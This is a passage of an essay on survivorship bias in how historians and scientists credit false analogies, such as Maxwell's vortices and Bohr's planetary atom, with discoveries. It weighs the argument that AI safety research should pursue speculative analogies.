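# Survivorship bias in the history of fruitful false analogies

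## Two famous false pictures and the argument built on them

An analogy carries relations from a familiar system (the source) over to a less understood one (the target). Two of the best-known analogies in physics turned out to be wrong about their targets. In 1861 and 1862 James Clerk Maxwell pictured the magnetic field as a mass of tiny vortices, and in 1913 Niels Bohr pictured the atom as a miniature solar system. Magnetic fields contain no such vortices, and electrons do not orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. Yet Maxwell's work led him to the theory that light is an electromagnetic wave, and Bohr's led him to an explanation of the colours of light that hydrogen emits.

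People who defend speculative analogies often cite these two cases. If a wrong picture can accompany such a large discovery, they argue, nobody should dismiss an analogy just because it is loose or probably false. Some writers on AI safety argue the same way. But people may remember Maxwell and Bohr because they succeeded, while many other analogies may have gone nowhere and left little trace.

### Maxwell's vortices

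Michael Faraday had described magnetism through lines of force, the curves that iron filings trace around a magnet. Maxwell wanted a mechanism to explain them. In *On Physical Lines of Force* he filled space with small vortices spinning about those lines. A spinning vortex pushes outwards and pulls in along its axis, roughly as magnetic lines do. But neighbouring vortices that spin the same way move in opposite directions where they touch. Engineers who want two gears to turn the same way put an "idle wheel" between them, so Maxwell put a layer of small round particles between the vortices. He took these particles to be electricity, which made a current when they travelled.

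Maxwell then made the vortex cells elastic. An electric force could now push the particles slightly out of place even in an insulator, and he counted this displacement as a current while it was changing. It is now called the displacement current. An elastic medium carries waves, and Maxwell used other people's electrical measurements to calculate their speed as 193,088 miles per second. This was close to the measured speed of light, 195,647 miles per second, so he concluded that light was a wave in the same medium.

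Longair (2015) recounts in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’* that Maxwell rebuilt the theory in 1865 without the vortices and wheels. Heinrich Hertz produced the predicted waves about ten years after Maxwell's death in 1879 and found that they moved at almost exactly the speed of light. The machinery was the false part, and physicists now treat the field as basic.

### Bohr's planetary atom

Bohr started from Ernest Rutherford's finding that an atom has a small, heavy nucleus. He set the electrons circling it and added a rule that they, unlike planets, can occupy only certain orbits. An electron gives off light when it drops to a lower orbit, and the energy it loses determines the colour. For a single electron around a nucleus of charge Z, the energy of orbit number n is −13.6 × Z²/n² electronvolts. In hydrogen, where Z is 1, a drop from orbit 3 to orbit 2 releases about 1.9 electronvolts,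 which is red light.

Ionised helium also has a single electron, but its nucleus has twice the charge, so its energies are four times as large, apart from a small correction for the mass of the nucleus. Bohr's figures for the light it emits were right to several decimal places. According to *The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades* (Vickers, 2018), Einstein reportedly responded, "The theory of Bohr must then be right."

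Bohr's model of the atom was false. Electrons do not orbit, and an electron in an atom does not have an exact position at an exact time. Scientific American's *Why It's Okay to Teach Wrong Ideas in Physics* explains that the model also did badly on every element beyond hydrogen. Quantum mechanics had replaced it by the later 1920s. Some of it lasted, including the fixed energies and another physicist's addition, the idea that two electrons can share an orbit.

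### Two ways to use an analogy

In an 1856 essay that Longair quotes, Maxwell had described his method, explaining that two pairs of things may differ widely while the relation within each pair is the same. In Bohr's analogy, the sun stands for the nucleus and a planet for an electron. In both systems, a pull that weakens with the square of the distance holds a light body in orbit, but the sun's heat and size do not carry over to the nucleus. Both analogies were distant, meaning that the source came from a different field than the target (gear trains and magnetism for Maxwell, astronomy and atoms for Bohr).

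People can use an analogy heuristically, to find something to try, such as a calculation, an experiment or a quantity worth defining. They can also use it evidentially, as a reason to believe a conclusion about the target. Somebody who says "atoms may be like solar systems, so let's work out what orbits would imply" is using the comparison heuristically. The argument "atoms are like solar systems, so electrons must orbit" uses it evidentially, which requires atoms to resemble solar systems in the respect that matters.

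Maxwell treated part of his picture as a working device and thought another part probable. He wrote in *On Physical Lines of Force* that he did not put forward the rolling particles as something existing in nature, and that a reader who kept their provisional character in mind would be "rather helped than hindered" by them. He also asked how far a match in mathematical form shows that two sets of phenomena are of the same kind, and pointed out that the matches already known had proved to be partial. He was less guarded about the vortices. Magnetism turns the plane of polarised light, and he agreed with William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, that something in the field must therefore really be rotating.

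The agreement between two measured speeds persuaded Maxwell about light, and that is much stronger evidence than a resemblance. Even so, it supported only some of his conclusions. Light is an electromagnetic wave, but the mechanical medium in which he thought it travelled does not exist. Physicists made a similar mistake with the atom. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld stretched Bohr's circular orbits into ellipses, allowed for relativity and derived an equation for the fine pattern of hydrogen's light. Vickers notes that Paul Dirac derived exactly the same equation in 1928 from modern quantum theory. The equation was correct, and many physicists of the day took that as proof that electrons follow such orbits, which they do not.

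A false analogy is one whose picture of the target turned out to be wrong in a central respect. It can still be fruitful, meaning that it led to a lasting result, method or question that would otherwise have come later or not at all. A discovery that merely came at about the same time as the analogy does not make it fruitful. An analogy that led to no such result, method or question is sterile.

### Survivorship bias, and a case where somebody measured it

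Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population from the members that passed some filter and so remain visible. Economists have measured this error in mutual funds, which pool many people's savings and invest them. Fund companies close funds that do badly or merge them into others. McDonald (2004), in *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns*, reported that the databases fund companies and the press generally used at the time left out the records of these dead funds. An average taken from such a database covers only the surviving funds.

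Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, gathered data on all the diversified US stock funds they could identify from 1962 to 1995, including those no longer running. Of the 2,071 funds, 1,346 were still running at the end of the period and 725 were not. The defunct funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The survivors fell short of a standard benchmark by 0.07% a month and the full set by 0.15%, so looking only at survivors would have missed about half of the shortfall.

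The error also grew with the length of the record, from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Carhart and colleagues' explanation is that funds tend to disappear after several poor years rather than one, so the filter has a larger effect over a long period.

Other estimates are similar. Carhart's earlier working paper, *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (1997), lists three: 1.4% a year, 0.8% a year, and between zero and 2%, depending on the model. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, in-house research from the fund company Dimensional, gives 0.60% a year for the median US stock fund between 1991 and 2020.

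The estimate of zero to two percent comes from *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996), whose method matters more here than its number. They followed the funds that existed at the end of 1976, and when a fund merged they worked out its return from the terms of the merger. They could do this because a printed directory had listed the funds in 1977, before anybody knew which ones would fail. Correcting for survivorship bias requires a list of that kind. Even in finance the records are incomplete. Carhart and colleagues found no returns for 53 of their 725 dead funds, often because the funds had been too small for any published source to cover.

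Science has no such directory for analogies. Journals come closest, but a physicist who gives up on an analogy after a month will usually publish nothing about it. A few unsuccessful analogies are recorded in the papers that proposed successful ones. *On Physical Lines of Force* compares Maxwell's theory with a rival one by Professor Challis, who took magnetism to be a fluid flowing along the lines of force. That is a start on a list of the pictures of magnetism in circulation around 1860, but Maxwell, who had a competing theory, chose what to include.

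A complete list would provide the base rate, the share of fruitful analogies among all the analogies in a stated population. The denominator is the full population, failures included. Suppose historians can name ten fruitful false analogies. If scientists tried twenty analogies of that sort, the base rate is one in two. If they tried ten thousand, it is one in a thousand, though the ten famous cases would look the same.

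The comparison with mutual funds is itself a distant analogy, so it deserves the same caution. It suggests where to look for the error, but not how large the error is in science. About two thirds of the funds in the 2002 study survived, and the share of analogies that anyone remembers could be far smaller.

### The argument from history

Defenders of speculative analogy rarely spell the argument out in full. Written as premises, it runs roughly like this:

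1. The famous analogies, Maxwell's vortices and Bohr's orbits among them, were false.
2. They caused the discoveries that came with them.
3. They are typical of speculative analogies.
4. If false analogies have caused great discoveries, and if such cases are typical, then speculative analogies are worth pursuing.
5. AI safety is enough like past science for the lesson to carry over.

The conclusion is that people working on AI safety should pursue speculative analogies, including ones that look shaky.

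The claim that the pictures were false is the safest of these claims, but both pictures had true parts. Vickers says that Bohr was lucky, because his model contained just enough truth for the helium prediction to work. Someone could fairly object that the true parts produced the successes and the false parts contributed nothing, which bears directly on the claim about causes. Historians disagree about how far Maxwell relied on the vortices to reach the displacement current. If he would have reached it as quickly without them, his case is no evidence that false pictures are useful.

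Survivorship bias bears on the claim that the cases are typical. Adding more famous cases doesn't help much, because they are successes too. Vickers, for example, adds James Hutton, the eighteenth-century geologist who compared the Earth to an organic body that keeps renewing itself and correctly predicted that veins of granite would run through other rocks. Vickers also thinks that radically false theories usually produce radically false predictions. He offers no count to support this, but if he is right, the remembered cases are unusual.

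Survivorship bias does not affect a weaker version of the argument, which claims only that a false picture can be fruitful. One good case is enough to show that, however many failures have been forgotten. The Scientific American article mostly makes this weaker claim, quoting a chemistry teacher who says that somewhat wrong information can be "enormously useful" in changing how a field thinks. It also says that today's imperfect models in climate science and pharmacology can help in the way Bohr's did. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from the record of those models, since Bohr's success can't show how often imperfect models succeed.

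Anyone who claims that speculative analogies are worth pursuing needs some idea of how often they succeed, how much time and money they take, and how valuable the successes are. Pursuing an idea means spending resources on developing or testing it, while accepting it means believing it, and a person can sensibly pursue an idea that they think is probably false. A low success rate would therefore not defeat the argument for pursuit by itself, because a rare success can be worth more than the resources spent on many small failures. It would do much more damage to anyone who treats the history as a reason for acceptance.

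Whether the lesson carries over to AI safety depends partly on how quickly researchers can detect a bad analogy. Maxwell could check his wave speed against a published figure for the speed of light. Bohr's contemporaries could compare his predictions with the light helium emits, and within a few years they saw that his model failed for heavier elements. If a field has to wait longer for such a check, or may not get one before it has to act, each false analogy it pursues would do it more harm than Maxwell's or Bohr's did them.

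## Whether the famous analogies earned their credit

The second premise of the argument from history is that the famous false analogies caused the discoveries that came with them. Checking this requires a definition of what lasting result counts, and a way to tell whether the analogy caused it.

### What counts as fruit

An analogy can lead to a true result about its target, such as the discovery that light is an electromagnetic wave. It can lead to a lasting method, such as the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, which physicists still use to estimate how tightly nuclei hold together. It can also raise a good question or produce a result in a different field from the one its inventor was working in.

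Almost any wrong idea raises questions, so the questions an analogy raised need a stricter test than its other contributions. A question should count only if someone later answered it and the answer lasted.

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a result would have come as soon without the analogy, but several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Someone else may have reached the same result another way. The discoverer's letters and drafts may show whether the discoverer was using the analogy before the result appeared or only afterward. The decisive step may use a feature peculiar to the source, such as the elasticity of a vortex, or only what the discoverer already knew about the target.

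An analogy can deserve partial credit for a discovery. If a rival would have found the same thing five years later, the analogy brought the discovery forward by five years, which is worth something but much less than the discovery itself.

### Kelvin's vortex atom

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed that a vortex ring in a frictionless fluid would last forever. Early in 1867 the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait built a device for making smoke rings. After watching the rings, his friend Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then thought filled all space. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, writes that Maxwell's recent success with vortex models had encouraged Kelvin. So Kelvin was already doing what modern defenders of analogy recommend.

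The idea that atoms were vortex rings was attractive because the rings were permanent, as atoms seemed to be. Rings can also be knotted in many ways, so each chemical element could be a different knot. The rings could vibrate, which might explain why each element gives off its own colours of light. More than a dozen British physicists and mathematicians worked on the theory. Atoms are not vortices, and Falconer concludes that the British group failed in its physical aims but contributed a good deal to the study of fluids and to topology, which studies the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching.

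The study of knots is the clearest product of Kelvin's theory. According to *History of Knot Theory*, Tait wrote that the theory had led him to consider the form of knots, and that he classified them by the number of times the string crosses itself. He listed the knots with up to seven crossings. Stoimenow (2007), in *Tait's conjectures and odd crossing number amphicheiral knots*, reports that modern tables go up to 17 crossings and have millions of entries. He also announced a solution to what may have been the last of Tait's open problems, more than a century after Tait raised it.

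The vortex atom was a fruitful false analogy by the definition above, because it led to a result in another field and Tait named it as his reason for starting his work on knots. It is less clear what would have happened without the analogy, since the German mathematician Johann Listing also studied knots early on and had stated that the simplest knot differs from its mirror image. Mathematicians would probably have made tables of knots eventually, but Tait made his when he did because he thought he was making a table of the elements.

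Anyone counting successful analogies has to say what they mean by success. Physicists learned nothing true about atoms from the vortex theory. If a result in any field is enough, almost any idea will qualify given enough effort, because a dozen able people working for years on a wrong idea will usually prove a theorem or two. It is fairer to record the vortex atom as a failure in explaining atoms and a success elsewhere, and to count the two separately.

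### How Maxwell reached the extra term

Maxwell's case turns on one term in one equation. Ampère's law relates an electric current to the magnetic field around it. In modern notation it reads

curl B = μ₀J

where B is the magnetic field, J is the current through each unit of area, μ₀ is a constant, and the curl measures how strongly a field circulates around a point. Nappo, in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, points out that Maxwell knew in 1856 that Ampère had experimented only on closed circuits, in which the current returns to where it started. Whether the law held for other currents was an open question.

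In the vortex model every symbol had a mechanical meaning. The spin of a vortex stood for the strength of the magnetic field, and the movement of the small particles between the vortices stood for the current. If two neighbouring vortices spin equally fast, the particles between them turn on the spot, but if one spins faster, it carries them along. A current therefore goes with a difference in spin between neighbours, which the curl measures, so the model reproduced Ampère's law.

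By the end of the second part of *On Physical Lines of Force*, Maxwell's vortex model covered magnets and the currents that a changing magnetic field produces, but not static electricity. In an insulator, the particles can't travel from one vortex to the next. Once Maxwell made the vortices elastic, an electric force could shift the particles slightly by distorting the vortices. Nappo lists Maxwell's reasons for the change. Insulators between charged plates behave as though something in them strains and recovers. The mechanism also had to be elastic for the particles to roll against the vortices without losing energy. And the wave theory of light already required an elastic ether.

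The particles count as a current while they are shifting, so Maxwell added a term for the rate at which the electric field E changes:

curl B = μ₀J + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t

ε₀ is a second constant, related to electric fields. Waves in an elastic material travel at the square root of the ratio of its stiffness to its density, and Maxwell used this formula to calculate the speed that turned out to match light's.

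Textbooks now justify the displacement current term differently. Suppose a current I is charging two metal plates with a gap between them. Ampère's law relates the magnetic field along a loop around the wire to the current through any surface bordered by that loop. A flat surface cuts the wire, so the current through it is I. A surface that bulges out and passes through the gap cuts no wire, so the current through it is zero, and the old law contradicts itself. If the plates have area A and charge Q, the electric field between them is Q/(ε₀A). The new term is ε₀A times this field's rate of change, which is dQ/dt, or I, so both surfaces now give the same answer.

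This argument doesn't involve vortices, but a careful person following it might still not have found Maxwell's full term. Any electric field splits into a part that spreads out from charges and a part that circulates. According to Nappo's notes, the physicist Harold Zapolski pointed out in 1986 that the spreading part alone is enough to repair the contradiction. Maxwell included both parts, and light waves in empty space belong to the circulating part. Someone who only repaired the law could therefore have failed to predict light.

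### Whether the vortices deserve the credit

Siegel (1992), in *The introduction of the displacement current*, argues that the displacement current arose as a mechanical calculation inside Maxwell's vortex model. Maxwell's immediate aim was to extend the vortex theory to static electricity, and the new term originally represented the flow of the small particles as the vortices changed shape. Siegel adds that the equations also had an electromagnetic meaning, and that the term's importance went beyond the model.

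Chalmers (2001), in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*, argues that Maxwell succeeded despite his attempts to reduce electromagnetism to mechanics. He points out that by the end of the nineteenth century, physicists had come to treat electric charge and the field as basic, alongside mass. He is right about how physics turned out, but that doesn't settle how Maxwell arrived at the displacement current term in 1861, since a person can take a useful step while aiming at something impossible.

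Chalmers had also made a more direct charge in 1986, following the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem. They argued that Maxwell already had the equations in mind, because he wanted to reduce light to electromagnetism, and used the vortices to hide this. Their best evidence is that Maxwell made a mistake in the theory of elasticity that happened to help him.

According to Nappo, Siegel replies that Maxwell probably expected a simple relation between the stiffness and density of his medium and was misled by it, and that the suspicious-looking assumptions approximated values Maxwell thought likely, such as those for nearly spherical vortices. Maxwell also said in a letter that he had worked out the formulae in the country, before he saw the electrical measurement that gave him the speed. Siegel has the stronger case, because the published derivation uses the vortices, the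 letter supports it, and the opposing case depends on reading a motive into an algebraic slip.

Scholars also disagree about how Maxwell used the analogy. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian thinks he used it only heuristically and held back from concluding that light and electromagnetism share a medium. Siegel thinks he seriously hypothesized that the vortices exist. Nappo argues that Maxwell's analogies were both illustrative, giving him a clear physical idea to attach to his equations, and inductive, giving him fairly strong though fallible reasons to expect the target to share further features with the source.

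In the first section's terms, Nappo argues that Maxwell's use of the analogy was evidential as well as heuristic. Nappo's best evidence is a letter to Faraday, in which Maxwell wrote that there was now strong reason to believe that light and electromagnetism share one medium, "whether my theory is a fact or not". The letter is hard to reconcile with Nersessian's reading. It also shows that Maxwell thought his conclusion could still hold without the vortices, which it did.

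Nappo's account supports the defenders of analogy less than it might seem to. On his reading, the vortex model counted as evidence because Maxwell had made it reproduce magnetism, induced currents and static electricity while conserving energy. Maxwell could therefore trust a further coincidence between the model and light more than one between light and an arbitrary picture. A loose resemblance that nobody has tested in this way is weaker evidence.

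Maxwell took the vortices out of his theory in 1865, and in an 1867 letter he compared the old machinery to an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. Historians often say that he removed the scaffolding once the building was up. In the preprint *The Whittaker-Maxwell Scaffolding*, Mendoza Urán (2026) objects that the vortices were more like a metalworker's paper template, which is thrown away after it has fixed the shape of the piece. She finds traces of the model throughout the modern equations, including the curl, which used to describe spinning vortices.

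Some of those traces predate the vortex model. Maxwell had already recovered Ampère's original law in his 1856 paper, using an analogy with fluid flowing through tubes, and anyone can observe the circulation of a magnetic field around a wire with a compass. Only the displacement current, the extra term Maxwell added to Ampère's law, can be credited to the vortex model.

### The same conclusion without an ether

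In January 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz told the Royal Danish Academy that light consists of electrical currents. Kragh (2018), in *Ludvig Lorenz (1867) on Light and Electricity*, describes the theory as independent of Maxwell and has translated the popular version that Lorenz published the same year. Lorenz's work is the nearest thing to a test of whether an electrical theory of light could be reached without Maxwell's analogy.

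Lorenz started from Gustav Kirchhoff's 1857 equations for currents in conductors, which assumed that electrical effects cross any distance instantly. Lorenz argued that no experiment could prove this, because a very high speed would look the same. He therefore rewrote the equations so that the effects took time to travel, and made sure his version agreed with Kirchhoff's for ordinary slow currents.

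The new equations allowed currents that vibrate from side to side while the disturbance moves forward, as light does. The speed of the disturbance, calculated from the electrical measurements Maxwell had used, came out equal to the speed of light. Apart from one term, the equations matched those Lorenz had earlier worked out for light. The extra term mattered only in good conductors, where it implied that light is absorbed, which fits the fact that metals are opaque.

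He did all this while calling it "most unscientific" to invent a new substance such as the ether without much better evidence. He thought physicists had believed in it only because they pictured light as being like sound, which needs something to travel through. (The sound analogy is another mixed case. Light does behave as a wave, but the medium was a mistake.)

A physicist who distrusted mechanical pictures reached Maxwell's most famous conclusion about five years after the vortex paper. If that conclusion were the whole discovery, the vortex analogy would have sped it up by five years at most.

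Lorenz didn't get everything Maxwell did, though. Kragh calls his theory formally equivalent to Maxwell's but physically quite different. Lorenz treated light as ordinary currents in a very poor conductor, so he still needed conducting material between the stars, and he suggested a thin gas. According to *Ludvig Lorenz, Electromagnetism, and the Theory of Telephone Currents* (2016), the theory had no counterpart to the displacement current in a perfect insulator, could not be extended to such materials, and did not use the magnetic field at all. Hardly anybody built on it, although it appeared in leading journals in German and English. One reason Kragh gives is that Lorenz never followed it up.

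Other routes to Maxwell's results existed. Ariew and Barker (1986), in *Duhem on Maxwell*, note that a theory by Helmholtz, once adjusted, agreed with Maxwell's later theories wherever the two could be tested. But Helmholtz published after Maxwell, so his theory is weaker evidence than Lorenz's about what would have happened if Maxwell had never thought of vortices.

Mendoza Urán objects to this line of argument. She says that almost any result can be reached in another way, and that we learn nothing from this about how the original route shaped the result. She has a point if the aim is to understand Maxwell's equations. But the alternative route matters a great deal when deciding whether to spend time on speculative analogies, because the benefit of an analogy is the difference between having it and not having it.

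The vortex model probably deserves credit for the idea that the extra term is a property of insulators and empty space. It probably also made the electrical theory of light arrive some years earlier, but it doesn't deserve credit for the whole theory.

### Bohr's orbits and Bohr's rule

Bohr's atom had two main ingredients, and the mathematics is short enough to show what each one contributed.

Take an electron of mass m and charge e moving at speed v in a circle of radius r around a nucleus of charge Ze. The electrical pull holds it in its circle, so kZe²/r² = mv²/r, where k is the constant in the law of electrical force. Adding the energy of motion to the energy of position gives a total of

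E = −kZe²/2r

The planetary picture on its own puts no restriction on the orbital radius r, so the energy E can take any value. An electron obeying the physics of 1913 would also radiate at the frequency of its orbit, giving off a continuous range of colours as it spiralled into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second.

The other ingredient is the quantum condition, which allows only those orbits for which mvr = nh/2π. Here n is a whole number and h is Planck's constant, which came from the study of heat radiation. Eliminating v and r from these equations gives

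E = −2π²mk²Z²e⁴/(n²h²)

which is the −13.6 × Z²/n² electronvolts of the first section. Bohr also set the frequency of the light from a jump between orbits equal to the energy lost divided by h. In doing so he threw out what the planetary picture implied about light, namely that its frequency should match that of the orbit.

The sharp spectral lines in Bohr's model came from the quantum condition and the rule about jumps. The orbits supplied the link between energy and size, without which Bohr could not have calculated the value of 13.6 electron volts.

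It is still unclear how much the solar system analogy contributed to Bohr's model of the atom. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had measured the electrical force between charges in the 1780s and found that it weakens with the square of the distance. Given a heavy nucleus, a light electron and Coulomb's law, circular orbits follow from ordinary mechanics, whether or not anybody thinks of planets. Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had also found a formula for the pattern in hydrogen's light in 1885, by fitting whole numbers to the measurements. Bohr later recalled that everything became clear to him when he saw it.

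The quantum condition could also work with a different picture of the atom. In 1910 the Austrian physicist Arthur Haas applied Planck's constant to a rival model, in which the electron moves in a ball of positive charge. He got the right size for the hydrogen atom, but his value for the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of its light, was wrong by a factor of eight. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger got Bohr's energies exactly from a wave equation that kept Coulomb's law and Planck's constant but dropped the orbits.

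Schrödinger came after physicists had spent thirteen years on Bohr's atom, so his work can't show how physics would have developed without Bohr's model. Bohr's theory was certainly fruitful. It raised the question of why only some energies are allowed, and the physicists who answered that question created quantum mechanics. But most of the credit belongs to the quantum condition. The planetary comparison deserves a smaller share, for encouraging physicists to borrow the mathematics of astronomy, as Arnold Sommerfeld did with his elliptical orbits.

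### Rutherford's solar system and Kekulé's snake

Ernest Rutherford's 1911 paper based its case for the nucleus on experimental results. His colleagues had fired alpha particles, which are small and positively charged, at thin metal foil, and a few had bounced back. Rutherford calculated that only a very small, concentrated charge could have turned them back. The paper doesn't support the impression, often given by textbooks, that he discovered the nucleus by comparing the atom to the solar system.

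In 1911, Rutherford noted that his main results were the same whether the atom's central charge was positive or negative, and he said that the atom's stability need not be considered at that stage. A solar system needs an attracting centre and stable orbits, and his argument depended on neither. He mentioned a "Saturnian" atom, with electrons in rings, that the Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka had proposed in 1904. The French physicist Jean Perrin had compared atoms to small solar systems in 1901. The comparison had been around for a decade without leading to the nucleus, which Rutherford instead inferred from scattering experiments.

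In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. At a celebration in his honour in 1890, he said the idea had come to him as he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Nobody else could confirm the dream, and he was recounting it 25 years after proposing the ring. In the 1980s the chemist John Wotiz and his colleague Susanna Rudofsky argued that he had made it up. The historian Alan Rocke has defended the story as plausible.

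Even if the ring structure of benzene did come to Kekulé in a dream, he already had a good deal to work with. He believed that carbon atoms form four bonds and link to one another. An open chain of six carbon atoms joined by single bonds holds fourteen hydrogen atoms, but benzene has only six, so it needed a different structure. Chemists were also finding that benzene's hydrogen atoms seemed to be interchangeable, which fits a ring but not a chain with two ends.

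A simpler reason to take Kekulé off the list is that benzene is a ring. The snake in his dream matched the molecule in the one respect that mattered, so it isn't an example of a false analogy leading to a discovery.

### Duhem's verdict on mechanical models

In *La Théorie physique* (1906), Duhem asked whether mechanical models lead to discoveries. He answered that their share in the progress of physics seemed to him "assez faible" (rather small). He thought that two confusions had made it look bigger.

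The first was about timing. He said that a physicist often builds a theory by abstract reasoning and somebody adds a model later. Readers remember the model, forget the reasoning and assume that the model came first. He compared such models to parasitic plants clinging to a tree that was already strong. One example was osmotic pressure, the pressure that builds up when water passes through a membrane into a solution. On his account, physicists and chemists established its laws from experiment and from thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and energy, and the pictures of moving molecules came later and contributed nothing.

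Kekulé and Rutherford would both fit this pattern, in which a memorable image became attached to a result that somebody had reached in another way. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed scientists at work and found that they used distant analogies mostly to explain things.

The other confusion was between models and analogies. Duhem called comparing the laws of two different subjects perhaps the surest and most fertile method that physicists had. Georg Ohm applied Joseph Fourier's equations for heat flow to electricity. The equations for steady temperatures and for electrical charge at rest are identical in form, so solving a problem in one subject also solves one in the other.

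Borrowings like these are analogies too. Even Duhem, the leading critic of mechanical models, objected only to pictures made of wheels, springs and vortices, not to analogy in general. He thought Kelvin had made all his great discoveries through abstract theory, and that Maxwell created his theory of light only when he gave up models and extended the existing theory of currents to the displacement current by analogy.

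Duhem conceded that it would be ridiculous to deny that models had ever led to anything, since even astrology had contributed to celestial mechanics. He also raised the hardest recent case against his own view. He said that the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had predicted from a mechanical theory that a magnet would split spectral lines, which led Pieter Zeeman to observe the splitting. He answered that Lorentz had a connected theory and not just a model, and that Zeeman's results then forced Lorentz to revise it. In fact Zeeman found the effect first, in 1896, as a broadening of the lines, and Lorentz then explained it and predicted how the light would be polarised.

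The best reply to Duhem begins with his own writing on Maxwell. Ariew and Barker quote his 1902 complaint that no well-observed phenomenon called for the displacement current and no logical necessity drove Maxwell to introduce it. If so, something else must have led Maxwell there. The extension by analogy that Duhem offered in 1906 describes the result well enough but, unlike the elastic vortices, doesn't explain why Maxwell thought an insulator should carry a current at all.

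Duhem also judged too early. He dismissed Johannes van der Waals's molecular equation for gases and liquids as too simple for accurate work, but molecules do exist, and students still learn the equation. Ariew and Barker trace his hostility to Maxwell largely to his belief that physical theories should grow continuously out of earlier ones, a rule that many working physicists ignored. When Duhem sent his study to the physicist Pierre Curie, Curie answered that French physicists could do with some of Maxwell's "incredible rashness".

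The success of molecular models is only a limited reply to Duhem. They succeeded because molecules exist, so they show the value of roughly true pictures and don't help defend false ones. Neither Duhem nor his critics counted failures. Duhem compared the successes of abstract theory with a few successes of mechanical models, but left out the many abstract theories that also went nowhere. His comparison shows which approach had the more impressive successes as of 1906, but not which succeeded more often.

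### How much the count is inflated

A careless list of fruitful false analogies would include all five cases discussed here: Maxwell, Bohr, Kelvin, Rutherford and Kekulé. But Kekulé's analogy was not false, and Rutherford did not use his to find the nucleus. Excluding them leaves three, so the careless count is too high by a factor of about 1.7. If only true results about the target count, Kelvin is also excluded and the factor is 2.5. A critic who attributes the success of Bohr's atom entirely to Coulomb's law would exclude Bohr too, leaving only Maxwell and a factor of five.

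These five are not a fair sample. Historians have argued about them because they are famous, and lesser-known analogies could deserve more or less credit. Scientists also hide some successes when they drop an analogy from the final version of their work, and nobody knows how many. If Maxwell had published only his 1865 paper, which left out the vortices, people would now cite his theory as a triumph of abstract reasoning.

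Even so, the size of the correction is useful. Suppose only six of the ten famous cases imagined in the first section survive this kind of scrutiny. If there were twenty attempts, the base rate falls from ten in twenty to six in twenty. If there were ten thousand, it falls from ten in ten thousand to six in ten thousand. Removing false credit changes the base rate by a factor of about two, or perhaps five on the harshest reading, while counting the forgotten attempts could change it by a factor of hundreds.

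## How failed analogies drop out of the record

The third premise of the argument from history is that Maxwell's vortices and Bohr's orbits are typical of speculative analogies, but nobody picked them at random. Before an analogy becomes a standard example, somebody has to think of it, mention it to colleagues, write it down and publish it. Other researchers have to cite it, textbook writers have to retell it, and a philosopher or essayist has to choose it to make a point. Some analogies drop out at every step. If the sterile ones drop out faster than the fruitful ones, the examples left at the end will make the original set look more fruitful than it was.

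### Guesses that nobody hears about

Michael Faraday described the earliest stage of this loss in an 1854 lecture on mental education. He said the world little knows how many of an investigator's theories are "crushed in silence and secrecy" by the investigator's own criticism. Even in the most successful cases, he thought, "not a tenth" of the suggestions, hopes and preliminary conclusions came true.

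Faraday was one of the best experimenters of his century, so his estimate carries some weight, but he hadn't counted anything. According to *Michael Faraday's Mental Exercises*, the lecture uses the language of confession, and Faraday, who had been preaching to his congregation since 1840, presented himself as one self-improver among many. A speaker urging humility has a reason to overstate his own failure rate. But Faraday offered the tenth as a ceiling for the best cases, so he may have thought the usual success rate was much lower.

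Twenty years later the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons made a similar point in a book on scientific method. He argued that great discoverers probably make more errors than lesser ones because they make more guesses, and that wrong guesses must outnumber right ones many times over. He added that the weakest analogies and the most absurd theories may pass through such a mind "and no record remain of more than the hundredth part".

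Faraday's tenth is a base rate, an estimate of the share of ideas that succeed, while Jevons's hundredth is a retention rate, an estimate of the share that leave any trace. Suppose an investigator has a thousand ideas, a hundred of them succeed, and ten of the thousand get written down. If the investigator writes down only successes, a historian will find ten ideas, all successful. If the investigator writes down ideas regardless of how they turned out, the historian will find about one success in ten, which is the right answer. So even heavy losses produce survivorship bias only if failures are lost at a higher rate than successes.

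Jevons thought that failed analogies drop out of the record, and his main evidence was the astronomer Johannes Kepler. Kepler found the laws of planetary motion, but his favourite theory compared the planets' orbits with the regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are identical. Jevons said we know about this and many other dead ends only because Kepler had "a curious pleasure" in writing out his mistakes, which most people are happy to forget. He ranked Faraday after Kepler because Faraday also recorded ideas that came to nothing. Both men were unusual, and someone who enjoys writing about failures may also pursue more of them than other people do.

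The rest of the book provides some further evidence. In writing about analogy itself, Jevons gave long accounts of how it had helped in algebra, astronomy and the study of waves, and a much shorter account of its failures. Although he knew about the problem better than almost anybody, he still had mostly successes to write about.

The psychologist Donald Campbell later built a general theory on the same idea, proposing in 1960 that creativity consists of blind variation followed by selective retention. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, notes that psychologists had not settled whether the theory was valid after more than fifty years. They disagree partly about what "blind" means, but the argument here relies only on selective retention, since failed analogies can vanish however people came up with them.

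### Ninety-nine analogies in sixteen meetings

The best evidence on what happens to an analogy after somebody says it aloud comes from Dunbar's *How scientists think*. Dunbar, a psychologist, spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university, following 19 research projects. He read drafts and grant proposals and interviewed the scientists, but they often couldn't remember how a concept had developed. Their weekly laboratory meetings were a much better source. At each meeting, one scientist presented new results, and the others questioned them and suggested explanations and experiments. Dunbar recorded the meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after.

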